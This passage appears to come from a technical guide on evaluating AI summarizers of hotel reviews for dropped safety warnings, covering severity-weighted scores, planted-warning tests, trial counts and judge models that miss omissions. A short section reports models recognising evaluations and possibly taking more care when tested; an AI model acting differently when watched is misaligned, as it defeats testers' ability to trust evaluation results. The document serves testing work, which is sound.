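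The invented hotel's summary scores (600 + 300 + 120)/3,000 = 0.34 without the warning and 1,025/4,000, or about 0.26, with it. Removing the mention of noise as well as the warning would raise the score to 0.45, and "Guests love the beach" on its own would score 0.60. Adding a sentence raises the score only if the share of reviews supporting it is above the summary's current average, so mentioning hospital stays would help only if more than 340 of the 1,000 reviews reported one. Vague wording also tends to score higher, because more reviews will support "issues with the food" than "hospital stays".

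The score is useful for its intended purpose. On 32 Amazon products with eight reviews each, summaries written by people scored 0.22 to 0.24, only slightly higher than the 0.18 to 0.19 for randomly chosen sentences. Picking the most widely supported sentences raised the score to 0.47, so summaries could reflect common opinions much better than the human-written ones did.

Malon also warns that a summarizer aimed at prevalent opinions may overlook rare dangers, such as a product catching fire. He suggests applying the method only to negative reviews, or searching the reviews for particular risks. Using only negative reviews would still favor a summary that omits the hotel's warning. If those reviews were the 120 about noise and the 5 about hospital stays, a summary that mentioned only noise would score 0.96, and adding the hospital stays would lower the score to 0.50. Searching for particular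 risks would work better, but it requires a list of risks.

### Weighting facts by severity

*Severity-weighted recall* gives each fact a weight for the harm that missing it could do. It is the sum of the weights of the facts in the summary, divided by the sum of the weights of all the facts:

*R* = Σ *wᵢcᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*,

where *wᵢ* is the weight of fact *i*, and *cᵢ* is 1 if the fact appears in the summary and 0 if it doesn't.

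Suppose the hotel's reviews contain nine minor facts, each with a weight of 1, and one severe fact, the hospital stays, with a weight of 10. A summary that omits only the hospital stays has an unweighted recall of 9/10, or 0.90, but a severity-weighted recall of 9/19, or 0.47. If it omitted one minor fact instead, its severity-weighted recall would be 18/19, or 0.95.

The score for omitting the warning depends heavily on its weight:

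| Weight of the severe fact | Only the warning is missing | Only the warning is present |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

With a weight of 10, a summary that contains only the warning already scores higher than one that contains everything except the warning. This may be right for a safety check, but most hotel sites would find a warning-only summary useless.

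The score depends on the length of the list as much as on the weight. With 90 minor facts instead of nine, a summary that omits the warning scores 90/100, which is 0.90 again. A program that splits the breakfast into separate facts about the coffee, the eggs and the fruit therefore makes the hospital stays count for less. Before comparing two summarizers, a developer should settle on one list of facts and use it for both.

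The same formula can weight facts by other kinds of importance. In *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026), a language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for how relevant it is to the user's question and how central it is to the topic, and these ratings determine the weights. A fact about hospital stays could score low if the question is about the beach. With all facts weighted equally, GPT-4o mini's answers on one test set had a precision of 33 per cent and a recall of 7 per cent. On another set, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. The models were answering questions rather than summarizing supplied documents.

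Another option is to learn importance from existing summaries. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a method for hospital records that estimates how likely a clinician would be to include a sentence's content in a summary, then separately checks whether the new summary includes it. Clinicians have good reasons to mention dangerous conditions, but a system trained on a hotel site's old summaries could learn to include praise such as "spotless" and leave out food poisoning.

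### MED-OMIT and the choice of weights

*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) presents an early score that weights omissions by importance, designed for summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. A language model lists the facts in the conversation and identifies the ones missing from the summary. It also lists possible diagnoses and uses them to rate each fact as critical, important or other. Omitting a critical fact adds 1 point to the score, an important one 0.5 and any other 0.1, so a lower score is better.

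In one example, the summary for a 49-year-old woman who complains of tiredness and dizziness leaves out five facts. The penalty is 1 point for omitting her low haemoglobin, 0.5 for her slightly reduced heart function, and 0.1 each for a trip to Vermont, two cheeseburgers and the absence of breathing trouble, for a total of 1.8.

MED-OMIT also protects rare clues. The model groups facts that support or count against a diagnosis for the same reason. If a group contains *k* facts, the penalty for omitting one is at least 1/*k*. Pain and swelling in the same place both suggest inflammation, so the penalty for omitting either is at least 0.5. If having eaten iceberg lettuce is the only evidence for a listeria infection, the penalty for omitting it is the full point, even if the infection is unlikely. Opinion prevalence instead gives a statement more weight when many reviews repeat it.

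Adding up penalties works less well for a hotel with 1,000 reviews. A 60-word summary might have to omit 200 minor facts, for a penalty of 20 points. Also omitting the hospital stays would raise the total only to 21.

Three doctors checked 330 facts and agreed with MED-OMIT 80 per cent of the time on whether the summary omitted a fact, and 89 per cent on the fact's importance. The second figure may be too high, because the doctors saw the model's importance rating before giving their own. For summaries by GPT-4, MED-OMIT's penalties barely correlated with ROUGE (0.003, where 0 means no correlation), so ROUGE couldn't have replaced them.

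Later medical scores use very different weights. CRIMSON gives urgent findings a weight of 1, and less serious ones 0.5, 0.25 or 0. *RadRef* (2026) weights each finding from 1 down to 0.1 by its relevance to the reason for the X-ray, then squares the weights, so the lowest becomes 0.01. If the hospital stays had the highest weight on each scale and the nine minor facts had the lowest weight above zero, omitting the warning would give a severity-weighted recall of 0.69 with CRIMSON's weights, 0.47 with MED-OMIT's and 0.08 with RadRef's.

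The weights depend on what the users need, so none of these results is the correct one. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a score whose weights can differ between emergency departments and cancer follow-up. Evidence from a small sample suggests that weighting helps modestly. In 50 cases marked by six radiologists, weighting CRIMSON's error counts by severity raised their rank correlation with the radiologists' counts of significant errors from 0.72–0.74 to 0.77–0.80.

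### Keeping severe facts out of the average

A developer can avoid choosing weights by reporting recall separately for each severity grade. In the example with ten facts, the summary without the warning would have a recall of 1.00 for minor facts and 0.00 for grade A. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for radiology reports, sorting findings into four levels and reporting recall for the top three levels together and for the top two. When radiologists marked 1,582 errors in CT reports for the same project, they considered only 29 per cent significant, so a plain count would mostly have counted trivial mistakes.

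With one severe fact per hotel, recall for grade A can only be 0 or 1, so the developer has to combine the results from many hotels and leave out those without a severe fact. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 hotels have a severe fact, and the summarizer omits all 50 warnings. If the other 950 hotels each count as a success, grade A recall appears to be 95 per cent when it is zero.

Another option is a pass-or-fail rule, under which a summary fails if it omits any grade A fact. This prevents good coverage of minor facts from making up for a lost warning. Suppose two summarizers each process 200 hotels, with nine minor facts of weight 1 and one severe fact of weight 10 per hotel. The first includes all the minor facts but omits the warning at 30 hotels. The second includes six minor facts per hotel but omits the warning at only 4 hotels. The first has the higher severity-weighted recall, 0.92 against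 0.83, and the severe fact's weight would have to exceed about 23 for the second to score higher. Under the pass-or-fail rule, the second summarizer, which is safer, passes 98 per cent of the time and the first 85 per cent.

*Remembered as Brief* (2026) uses a pass-or-fail rule for answers that may be missing critical information. Two judge models grade each critical item "yes", "vague" or "no", and the answer fails if both give the same item a "no". A disagreement between the judges counts as a pass, and so does a vague mention, but a hotel site may want to be stricter about both. A separate measure counts failed answers that give no sign that anything is missing.

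A pass-or-fail rule shouldn't be the only score, because it gives the same result to a summary that omits one of five severe facts and one that omits all five. A summarizer could also pass every time by mentioning hospital stays at every hotel, so the developer still needs a faithfulness score and a length limit.

Partial credit for softened warnings makes a score more informative, but it can also hide danger. If "a few guests had issues with the food" earns half credit for the hospital stays, severity-weighted recall rises from 0.47 with no warning to 0.74, although the line would hardly warn anyone.

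CRIMSON's formula is even more lenient at the top of the scale. A finding with weight *w* and one significant error in its details gets *w*/(*w* + 0.5) of its full credit, which is two thirds for an urgent finding (weight 1), half for a weight of 0.5 and a third for a weight of 0.25. The urgent finding loses the most points but keeps the largest share of its credit. RadMatch is stricter. If a draft report adds any doubt to a critical finding that the reference states firmly, RadMatch counts the finding as incorrect and gives it no credit.

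For hotel summaries, the stricter rule is better for grade A, and partial credit is fine for complaints about noise. The rule should still allow attributions such as "guests report".

### Critical information that is present but inadequate

Counting omissions alone can miss most of the damage to critical information. In *Beyond Omission*, Roy (2026) had three language models answer 157 requests in English, Bengali and a mixture of the two. Before running the models, he listed the information each answer needed. He marked an item as critical if leaving it out would create a serious safety risk, defeat the purpose of the request or distort an important decision or conclusion. This definition doesn't depend on how often the information occurs. Roy contrasts it with the older Pyramid method, which weights content by how many reference summaries contain it.

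A judge model scored each item and gave a reason if it earned less than full credit, such as "omitted", "incorrect" or "insufficient". No model omitted more than 3 per cent of critical items in any language. But the average score for critical items was 5 points lower in Bengali than in English, and the whole gap came from the two smaller models. For one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, the number of critical items below full credit rose from 35 in English to 67 in Bengali, but only 5 of the 32 extra failures were omissions.

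In one request, a user's files suddenly have unfamiliar extensions and won't open. Qwen's English answer correctly warned the user not to open, rename or delete them. Its Bengali answer recommended removing the virus and restoring the system, which could destroy evidence. A count of omissions would treat that item as present. In 79 of 81 cases, a human reviewer agreed with the judge model on whether an item was omitted.

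The low omission rate doesn't apply to review summaries, because Roy's models answered individual requests at length, whereas a summarizer has to condense 1,000 reviews into 60 words. Roy's categories are still useful for grade A facts. "Five reviews report hospital stays" would get full credit, "some guests had issues with the food" would be insufficient, and "one guest was hospitalised" would be incorrect. The two failures need different repairs, so the developer should record which one occurred, even if both fail the summary.

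## Testing a summarizer with planted warnings

Severe warnings are rare, so a developer who scores summaries of ordinary hotel reviews will have few cases to learn from. The developer can create more by inserting severe reports, called *planted warnings*, among real reviews. Because the developer knows what was planted in each set, they only need to read the summary to see whether it includes the warning.

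### Running the test

The tester first collects sets of about 1,000 reviews from real hotels and leaves out any set that already contains a grade A report. This makes the sample lean towards well-run hotels, whose reviews contain more praise than those of a hotel like the Riu Palace. To correct for this, the tester can add some hotels that have severe warnings, then remove the reviews containing those warnings and any others that mention the same incident.

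Next, the tester writes the warnings. The safest way is to adapt real reports from other hotels, changing the dates and names to fit. Five reports of one outbreak should be five different texts by guests who stayed in the same few weeks, because a system that removes duplicates would rightly keep only one of five identical texts. Each planted review replaces an ordinary one, so the set still has 1,000 reviews.

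The tester then runs a private copy of the whole system with the same settings as the live site, because posting invented reviews there would deceive travellers and harm the hotel. Giving the warning directly to the writing model would miss any losses in sampling, grouping and ranking.

A grader then marks each warning as kept, softened or dropped. A warning counts as kept if the summary includes both what happened and how serious it was. The grader should separately record summaries that get the facts wrong and pages where a safeguard withheld the summary.

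A judge model can do the first round of scoring. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) describes a similar task, checking whether 269 instructions from real coding sessions survived when an AI tool condensed the sessions. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, was given only the summary and the instructions. For each instruction, it wrote out its reasoning before choosing "preserved", "dropped" or "contradicted". An instruction counted as preserved if someone working from the summary alone would still know it, even if the wording had changed. For a hotel, the judge would check whether someone who read only the summary would know that guests had gone to hospital. It would also need a label for warnings that the summary softened.

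### Two controls

Suppose a tester plants a warning about illness in each of 100 sets of hotel reviews, and 40 of the summaries mention illness. Some of those summaries may refer to a real upset stomach in another review, and some models may mention illness for almost any hotel. The tester also summarizes each set without the planted warning. If 10 of those 100 summaries mention illness, the planted warnings account for about 30 of the 40 mentions.

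The other control is the comparison with cold coffee suggested earlier. The harmless remark should be as rare and as long as the warning, and have the same position and star rating. The table gives invented results for three summarizers, as the share of summaries that mention the planted problem:

| Summarizer | Hospital stay, 5 reviews | Cold coffee, 5 reviews | Hospital stay, 20 reviews | Cold coffee, 20 reviews |
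|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| C | 90% | 10% | 98% | 50% |

A responds only to frequency, while C also weighs severity. B tends to leave out severe content, perhaps because its prompt or training favours pleasant wording. A tester who planted only five hospital stays would get the same 10 per cent for A and B, although A needs a rule that exempts grade A reports from the frequency ranking and B probably needs a different prompt or model.

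### What else to vary

Planting the warning in 1, 2, 5 and 20 of 1,000 reviews covers the range from a first report to an outbreak. The low counts matter because the usual statistical flags need at least three reports. A system that keeps the warning when it appears in five reviews but drops it when it appears in only one or two probably has no separate route for first warnings.

The planted warning should be plain in some trials ("our son was in hospital with food poisoning") and indirect in others ("our son was on a drip for two nights"). *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection* (2026) reports a small check of a classifier on 30 reviews, 17 of which described a food safety risk. The classifier found 16 and missed one that mentioned only an "unpleasant smell". It was also less confident about ambiguous reviews than about those that named pests or acute illness.

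*Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses NoLiMa, a test that goes further by avoiding shared words between a planted fact and the question about it. For example, the text might state that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Answering requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden, just as summarizing requires knowing what a drip implies.

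The tester can give the same text one star in some trials and four in others to see whether the system relies on ratings to find warnings. The tester can also check the effect of position by placing the reports at the start, middle or end of the set, and by mentioning the hospital stay at the start or end of a review.

The length of a summary determines how much the system has to leave out. If the average review has 100 words, a 60-word summary of 1,000 reviews is about 1,700 times shorter than its source. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) measures how many facts survive at different degrees of compression, and argues that exact numbers and exceptions to general rules are lost first. If most guests loved a hotel, a review that reports a hospital stay is such an exception.

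Testing every combination of four frequencies, two severities, three positions in the set, two wordings, two ratings and three lengths would take 288 versions, or 86,400 summaries with 300 hotels. A smaller test covers all eight combinations of frequency and severity, then changes the other factors one at a time from a standard case. That takes 14 versions plus a control without a warning, or 4,500 summaries. It can miss harmful combinations, so it is worth adding a few likely ones, such as an indirect warning in a four-star review.

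### Other tests that plant or remove facts

The best-known early test, called "needle in a haystack", hides a sentence in a long text and asks the model a question about it. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*, from 2024, reports that Claude 3 Opus found the sentence 99.4 per cent of the time. But, like the position tests described earlier, this test gives the model a hint that a summarizer doesn't get, because the question indicates what to look for.

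In *Summary of a Haystack*, Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) tested a task closer to summarization. They had language models write sets of about 100 documents and placed each of about 62 specific facts in at least five of them. A summary scored 100 for a fact it covered fully, 50 for partial coverage and 0 for none. With the whole set as input, Claude 3 Opus averaged 76. The task was still easier than a hotel summary, because each prompt specified a subtopic and the number of points to write. The facts were also at least ten times as common as the invented hotel's hospital stays.

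The position of the relevant documents had a large effect on these older models. On a score that combined coverage with correct citations, GPT-4o got 11 when those documents were in random order, 14 when they came first and 24 when they came last. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best when they came first.

*Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (2023) varied the proportion of positive and negative film reviews and measured the sentiment of the summaries. The sentiment often changed little until the mix had changed a lot, then jumped from one to the other. If a current summarizer behaves this way, going from 5 hospital reports to 20 might not change its summary.

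*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) reports the closest test to planting a warning. It studied AI assistants that condense a long conversation when it no longer fits in the model's input. The researchers inserted 15 instructions, such as a request not to act without approval, into 50 histories from each of three collections. Each history had about 100,000 tokens, about as much text as 1,000 short hotel reviews. On average, the condensed versions kept only 17 per cent of the instructions. Input length had a clear effect in one collection, where the best systems kept about 90 per cent of the instructions in histories of 10,000 tokens but fewer in longer ones, although the summaries stayed about the same length.

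Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model with the condensed history would follow the lost instruction. They gave it a choice between two answers, so it could pick the right one by luck. To correct for this, they calculated

effective retention = (*c* − *b*) / (*u* − *b*),

where *c* is the share of right answers after condensing, *b* is the share when the instruction was never there, and *u* is the share when the researchers add it back after condensing. If these are 60, 50 and 90 per cent, effective retention is only 0.25.

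The most effective fix resembles the list of claims for hotel summaries. A separate program extracted the instructions and attached them to the condensed history, which kept more than 90 per cent of them in all three collections. Specifically requesting such instructions in the prompt kept fewer than 40 per cent in the collection of ordinary chats. But an instruction to an assistant differs from a guest's report of harm, and neither this test nor Laban and colleagues' compared a serious fact with an equally rare trivial one.

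Other tests remove facts instead of adding them. *AbsenceBench* (2025) deletes parts of a document, gives a model both versions, and asks it to list what is missing. Models performed poorly, and fewer deletions made the task harder. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* applies the same idea to clinical notes. Unlike planted warnings, these tests measure whether a model can find an omission rather than whether it leaves something out when summarizing.

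### COVERAGE-TRACE

COVERAGE-TRACE, the method by Karkehabadi and colleagues introduced earlier, measures how much less probable a finished summary becomes when a fact in its source changes. For a summary with *T* tokens *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*_T and a source *X*, a language model calculates the average log probability per token:

ℓ(*X*) = (1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(*s*ₜ | *X*, earlier tokens).

The method repeats this with the altered source *X*′ and takes the difference:

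Δ = ℓ(*X*) − ℓ(*X*′).

Suppose a 40-token summary mentions the hospital stays. Its average log-probability per token is −1.20 with the original reviews and −1.28 after a tester changes "hospital" to "pharmacy" in all five reports. The drop, Δ, is 0.08, so the whole summary becomes about 25 times less probable (e^(40 × 0.08)). A Δ close to zero suggests that a summary omits the changed detail. The full method averages Δ over up to three replacements, in case one is a poor choice.

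The 80 pairs of summaries came from 68 meeting transcripts. Each pair had a reference summary and a copy edited to remove one fact, usually a quantity, a qualification or the reason for a decision. Some of the edits were closer to softening, such as changing "nearly three quarters" of schools to "a large share". The researchers compared several changes to the source, using four fairly small models. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

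| Change to the source | Score across the four models |
|---|---|
| Replace the fact, average of up to three replacements | 0.76–0.83 |
| Replace the fact once | 0.71–0.78 |
| Delete the fact | 0.73–0.79 |
| Use a replacement meant for another example | 0.53–0.55 |
| Delete an unrelated passage | 0.49–0.53 |
| Replace the fact once, corrected for the effect of rewording | 0.59–0.62 |
| No change, using only the summary's probability | 0.58–0.60 |

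The method scored close to guessing when the changes were unrelated to the chosen fact, so it does respond to that fact. But it also responds to wording. In one example, changing "simple" to "straightforward" in the source reversed the ranking of the two summaries. After the correction for rewording, the method did barely better than a score that uses only the summary's probability, without changing the source. The researchers found construction errors in 12 of the 80 pairs, but leaving these out hardly changed the main results.

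The method might help trace the "lapses" in Kaia Coracesium's summary to their source. Tripadvisor could replace the harassment reports, then any complaints about slow service, and see which change makes that wording less probable. This use would be new and harder than the original tests, in which Karkehabadi and colleagues gave the models at most 3,500 characters of source text, about as much as six hotel reviews. The tester also needs the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

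### How many trials are enough

Suppose a summarizer keeps the warning in all 60 trials. If its true loss rate is *p*, the chance of no losses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest loss rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If a summarizer loses no warnings in 60 trials, its true loss rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent, or one warning in 20. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 trials without a loss.

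A good summarizer can easily fail such a strict test. If its true loss rate is 0.5 per cent, it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 trials without a loss. Allowing a few losses makes the test fairer but longer:

| Losses allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |

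The tester has to choose the row before running any trials. Adding trials after each lost warning until the result looks good would make the confidence level meaningless. The numbers also apply only to the version of the test that was run. Three hundred successes with a warning stated plainly in five reports don't show that the system would keep a warning stated indirectly in one.

Starting with 60 trials makes sense because a bad summarizer will be obvious by then. If it loses 30 of the 60 warnings, its true loss rate is probably between 37 and 63 per cent, and the developer can start fixing it without running the other 240 trials.

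### Trials that share the same reviews

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Suppose a tester has only 10 hotels and plants 30 different warnings at each, one at a time. In all 30 trials at a hotel, the warning competes with the same praise and complaints for 60 words, so if the summary has no room for one warning, it may have no room for the others. If all 30 trials at each hotel always had the same result, the 300 trials would provide only as much information as 10 independent ones. A perfect score would then be compatible with a loss rate of 26 per cent.

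In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that accounting for shared passages made the standard error (the typical error of an average score) about three times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Having a ninth as many questions would have a similar effect. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by only 10 per cent.

Miller's correction compares how far results from the same source differ from the average. If a summarizer loses no warnings, all the results are identical and the formula gives an error of zero, which is clearly too low. In that case, it is more cautious to count hotels instead of trials, so showing a loss rate below 1 per cent takes about 300 hotels. Reusing the same warning text at every hotel also makes the results depend on one another. Wang and colleagues' 750 trials per collection combined the same 15 instructions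 with the same 50 histories, so they contain less information than 750 independent trials would.

Summarizing the same set several times averages out the randomness in the model's writing but not the differences between hotels. A tester who can generate 300 summaries will usually learn more from summarizing 300 hotels once each than from summarizing 30 hotels ten times each.

Testing two versions of a summarizer on the same sets makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the old version loses 30 of 200 warnings and the new one loses 16, a difference of 7 percentage points. If the tester treats the two results as unrelated, the 95 per cent interval for the improvement runs from about 1 to 13 points. But if both versions lost the same 14 warnings, their results differ on only 18 hotels, and the new version did better on 16 of them. Comparing the results hotel by hotel narrows the interval to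 between 3 and 11 points.

### How the test can mislead

A planted review that doesn't fit its surroundings is easier to notice than a real one. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) makes the same criticism of tests that hide a sentence in unrelated text. In one such test by Anthropic, the hidden sentence was about pizza toppings and the other documents were about programming and startups. Claude 3 Opus found the sentence and said that someone might have inserted it "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". A planted warning that mentions a ski lift would stand out in the same way among reviews of a beach hotel.

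To check whether planted warnings stand out, the tester can show people ten reviews, one of them planted, and ask which is fake. If they pick the right one much more often than one time in ten, the warnings need rewriting. The tester should also include some hotels with real warnings, because real and planted text can give different results. Wang and colleagues tested 126 instructions already in the records of coding sessions. Most systems kept these more often than the planted ones, though never more than 28.6 per cent of them. In some sessions the AI had repeated the instruction while it worked, which gave the system another chance to keep it.

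A model may also recognise that it is being tested and take more care than it would on the live site. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models rated the evaluation as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time. The newest model from each of three major companies did better than its predecessors. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to judge a new model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

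Those studies didn't use hotel reviews, and a model that can identify a test when asked won't necessarily do so while summarizing. Real reviews and the live prompt should also contain few clues that it is being tested. The tester can ask the model whether each set of reviews comes from a test, both with and without the planted warning. If it answers yes more often with the warning, something about the warning is revealing the test.

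Disagreements about softened warnings can change the result more than any of this. Suppose 240 of 300 summaries keep the warning, 15 drop it and 45 soften it to a line such as "some guests were unwell after eating". The loss rate is 5 per cent if those 45 count as kept and 20 per cent if they count as lost. Laban and colleagues' human graders agreed fairly well on full, partial and no coverage, with a correlation of 0.77, but that still allows many disagreements about partial coverage. Two people should grade the summaries without knowing which system wrote them, and the tester should report softened and dropped warnings separately. When losses are rare, a person should also check the judge model's "kept" verdicts, because a few mistakes in them could hide every loss.

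The last risk is choosing warnings that the system was built to catch. If the prompt lists food poisoning, assault and fire, and the tester plants those same three dangers, a high score shows only that the summarizer catches what is on its list. Someone who hasn't seen the prompt should write the warnings and include other dangers, such as a pool drain that trapped a child's hair or a wardrobe that fell on a guest. If the summarizer keeps 98 per cent of the listed dangers and 60 per cent of the others, the developer should report both figures and keep some of the unlisted warnings secret for the next test.

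## Checking finished summaries for missing warnings

A tester who plants a warning knows what to look for in the summary. On a live site, nobody has a list of what a new summary of the invented hotel should contain, so a judge model or a person has to work out what is missing, preferably before travellers read it.

Nearly all the research on this task uses clinical text, such as notes that software writes from a conversation between a doctor and a patient. Such a note has a single source and should include most of what matters in it, whereas a summary of 1,000 hotel reviews rightly leaves out almost everything. Results from clinical notes can therefore suggest which checking methods are worth trying on reviews, but not how many warnings those methods would catch.

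### A test with 500 pairs of clinical notes

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, from August 2026, tests whether judge models can find omissions. The researchers work at Composo, a company that sells evaluation tools, but they released their test set and prompts so others can check the results.

The researchers needed notes with a known gap. Public collections pair consultations with clinicians' notes, but these notes were too unreliable to check summaries against. By the researchers' strict standard, all 98 notes they audited had at least one material discrepancy with the transcript, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 discrepancies per note. The researchers therefore had a model list the facts in each transcript without seeing any note. Other models audited the list, and the researchers used it to repair the clinician's note. On consultations the researchers had written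 themselves, the listing step recovered 646 of 650 known facts.

Each of the 500 pairs consists of a repaired note and a copy with one error. The error is a missing fact in 298 copies and an added or altered statement in the other 202, which serve as controls. Removing a fact was hard because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the note. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed inspection by other models. In the rest, the fact was usually still there or the note no longer read naturally. The main analysis used 293 of the omissions. In 150 the fact was gone completely, in 86 a fragment remained, and in 57 the note still stated the fact in full somewhere else.

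Two models graded how much each missing fact mattered. Without written criteria, two models barely agreed on such grades, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). With a written rubric, their kappa was 0.66. Under the rubric, a missing fact is "critical" if its omission might lead the next clinician to act differently or removes a safety net, such as advice to return if a headache gets worse. It is "supporting" if the omission only weakens the record, and "peripheral" otherwise.

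Comparing the two kappas overstates the rubric's effect, because they come from different pairs of models grading different items. With the original, harder set-up, agreement under the rubric was 0.50 to 0.56, still a large improvement. The rubric also made the models stricter. One graded 64 per cent of items as critical with it and 51 per cent without it. An outside clinician later graded 12 findings blind, matched the rubric's grade on nine and was one grade away on the other three. Hotel grades probably need written examples just as much, because "serious" is no more precise there.

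### Judges find what is there, not what is missing

The researchers built eight judges by combining three choices. Each judge checked either faithfulness alone or both faithfulness and completeness, answered with yes or no or a score from 0 to 10, and gave its verdict once or eight times. For each pair, they recorded whether the judge rated the flawed copy below the intact note, counting ties as half. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The judges' accuracy ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

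In use, a judge has no intact copy to compare with and must assess each note on its own. Under this condition, the best of the eight flagged 8.3 per cent of the notes with an omission and 6.5 per cent of the complete ones, hardly better than chance. The yes-or-no judges that checked completeness flagged 40 to 42 per cent of the notes with an omission, but also 32 per cent of the complete ones.

A judge from a second model family, Gemini, did better on single notes, catching about 20 per cent of those with an omission and flagging no more than 4 per cent of the complete ones. But it was still worse at detecting omissions, with paired scores of 0.55 and 0.68, than added or altered content, where it scored 0.95 and 0.96. Changing the model can therefore help, although this judge was also given time to reason and the first eight were not.

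People may not share this weakness. The researchers cite an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. That was a different task, so the comparison is only rough.

*AbsenceBench* found the same gap outside medicine in 2025. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter into poems, three models found nearly all of them, with F1 scores of about 99.5. When the researchers removed about a tenth of a poem's own lines, the same models scored between 30 and 74, even though they were also given the complete poem. A short program that compared the two versions could have solved the task.

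The suggested explanation is that attention, the mechanism that lets a language model draw on relevant words elsewhere in the input, has no words to draw on at a gap. To test this, the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap, which raised the scores of three models by 42 per cent on average. The result supports the explanation, but markers wouldn't fix the problem in summaries, because anyone who could place them would already know what was missing. The models tested are from 2025, and newer ones may be much better at comparing two versions of a poem.

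Karkehabadi and colleagues asked the small model Qwen2.5-14B eight times whether each of their meeting summaries had left something out, and scored each summary by the share of yes answers. These scores were only slightly better than guessing at detecting omissions (0.55, where guessing gives 0.5).

### Remedies that didn't work

The Composo researchers tried the obvious fixes. Telling a judge to check completeness made it flag more notes of both kinds, and asking for a score instead of yes or no made it flag fewer of both. Asking eight times instead of once slightly improved results on the paired comparison, but not enough to make any judge useful on single notes.

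Changing the wording of the judge's prompt had mixed results. The company's production prompt contained the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line reduced the share of omissions the judge caught from 16.4 to 13.1 per cent. An explicit instruction to report omissions raised the share to 25.6 per cent, and the false-alarm rate stayed at 12.1 per cent. This was the only change of wording that helped without adding false alarms, but the judge's paired score on omissions was still only 0.56.

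They also used a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt after examining its mistakes. One rewritten prompt scored 5.2 points higher than the original on the 20 consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 new ones. Picking the best of many prompts on a small test set can easily mislead a developer in the same way.

With more time to reason, one plain judge's paired score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. But its score on added and altered content also rose, and the gap between the two scores widened.

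### Listing the facts before checking them

A model asked "Is anything missing?" from a summary has no particular text to look for. It can answer a specific question, such as "Does the summary mention that guests went to hospital?", by searching the summary. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tests two methods that replace the open question with specific ones.

The first method runs in separate steps:

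1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second model removes unsupported or repeated facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. The judge checks each fact against the note and marks it as present, partly present or absent.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

This caught 24.6 per cent of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of the complete ones. It caught 39.7 per cent of the notes that had lost a critical fact.

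The second method puts the listing and checking into a single prompt. The prompt-rewriting program had produced this prompt in an early trial, but it failed there because the judge had no room to write out a list. With more room, the judge gave nearly all complete notes 10 out of 10, so the researchers flagged any note that scored lower. This caught 36.9 per cent of the notes with an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2 per cent.

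| Method | Flagged, with an omission | Flagged, complete |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges that give one overall answer | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps, flag if a critical fact is absent | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Listing and checking in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt costs about 5 cents per note, compared with 45 cents for the separate steps. But it returns only a score, while the separate steps identify the missing fact, so whoever handles the flag knows what to look for.

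Both methods still miss most omissions. If only one note in 20 had an omission, about two thirds of the flags from the separate steps and three quarters of those from the single prompt would be wrong.

Having a list accounts for only part of the improvement. When the researchers gave a plain judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its paired score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. With a separate verdict on each fact, it was 0.79. The rule for turning those verdicts into a decision also matters. One missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an average, so average coverage was 0.953 for complete notes and 0.929 for notes with an omission. On one subset of the notes, a threshold on that average caught 7.6 per cent of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6 per cent using the same verdicts, with the same false-alarm rate.

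The stepwise method resembles the way the researchers built their test, which may have given it an unfair advantage. They respond that a cruder list-based method with different prompts reached a similar paired score. A doctor also reviewed ten notes on which the stepwise method and the best ordinary judge disagreed. Without knowing which verdict came from which, the doctor agreed with the stepwise method every time. But the doctor was one of the researchers, and no outside clinician has reviewed the judges' verdicts.

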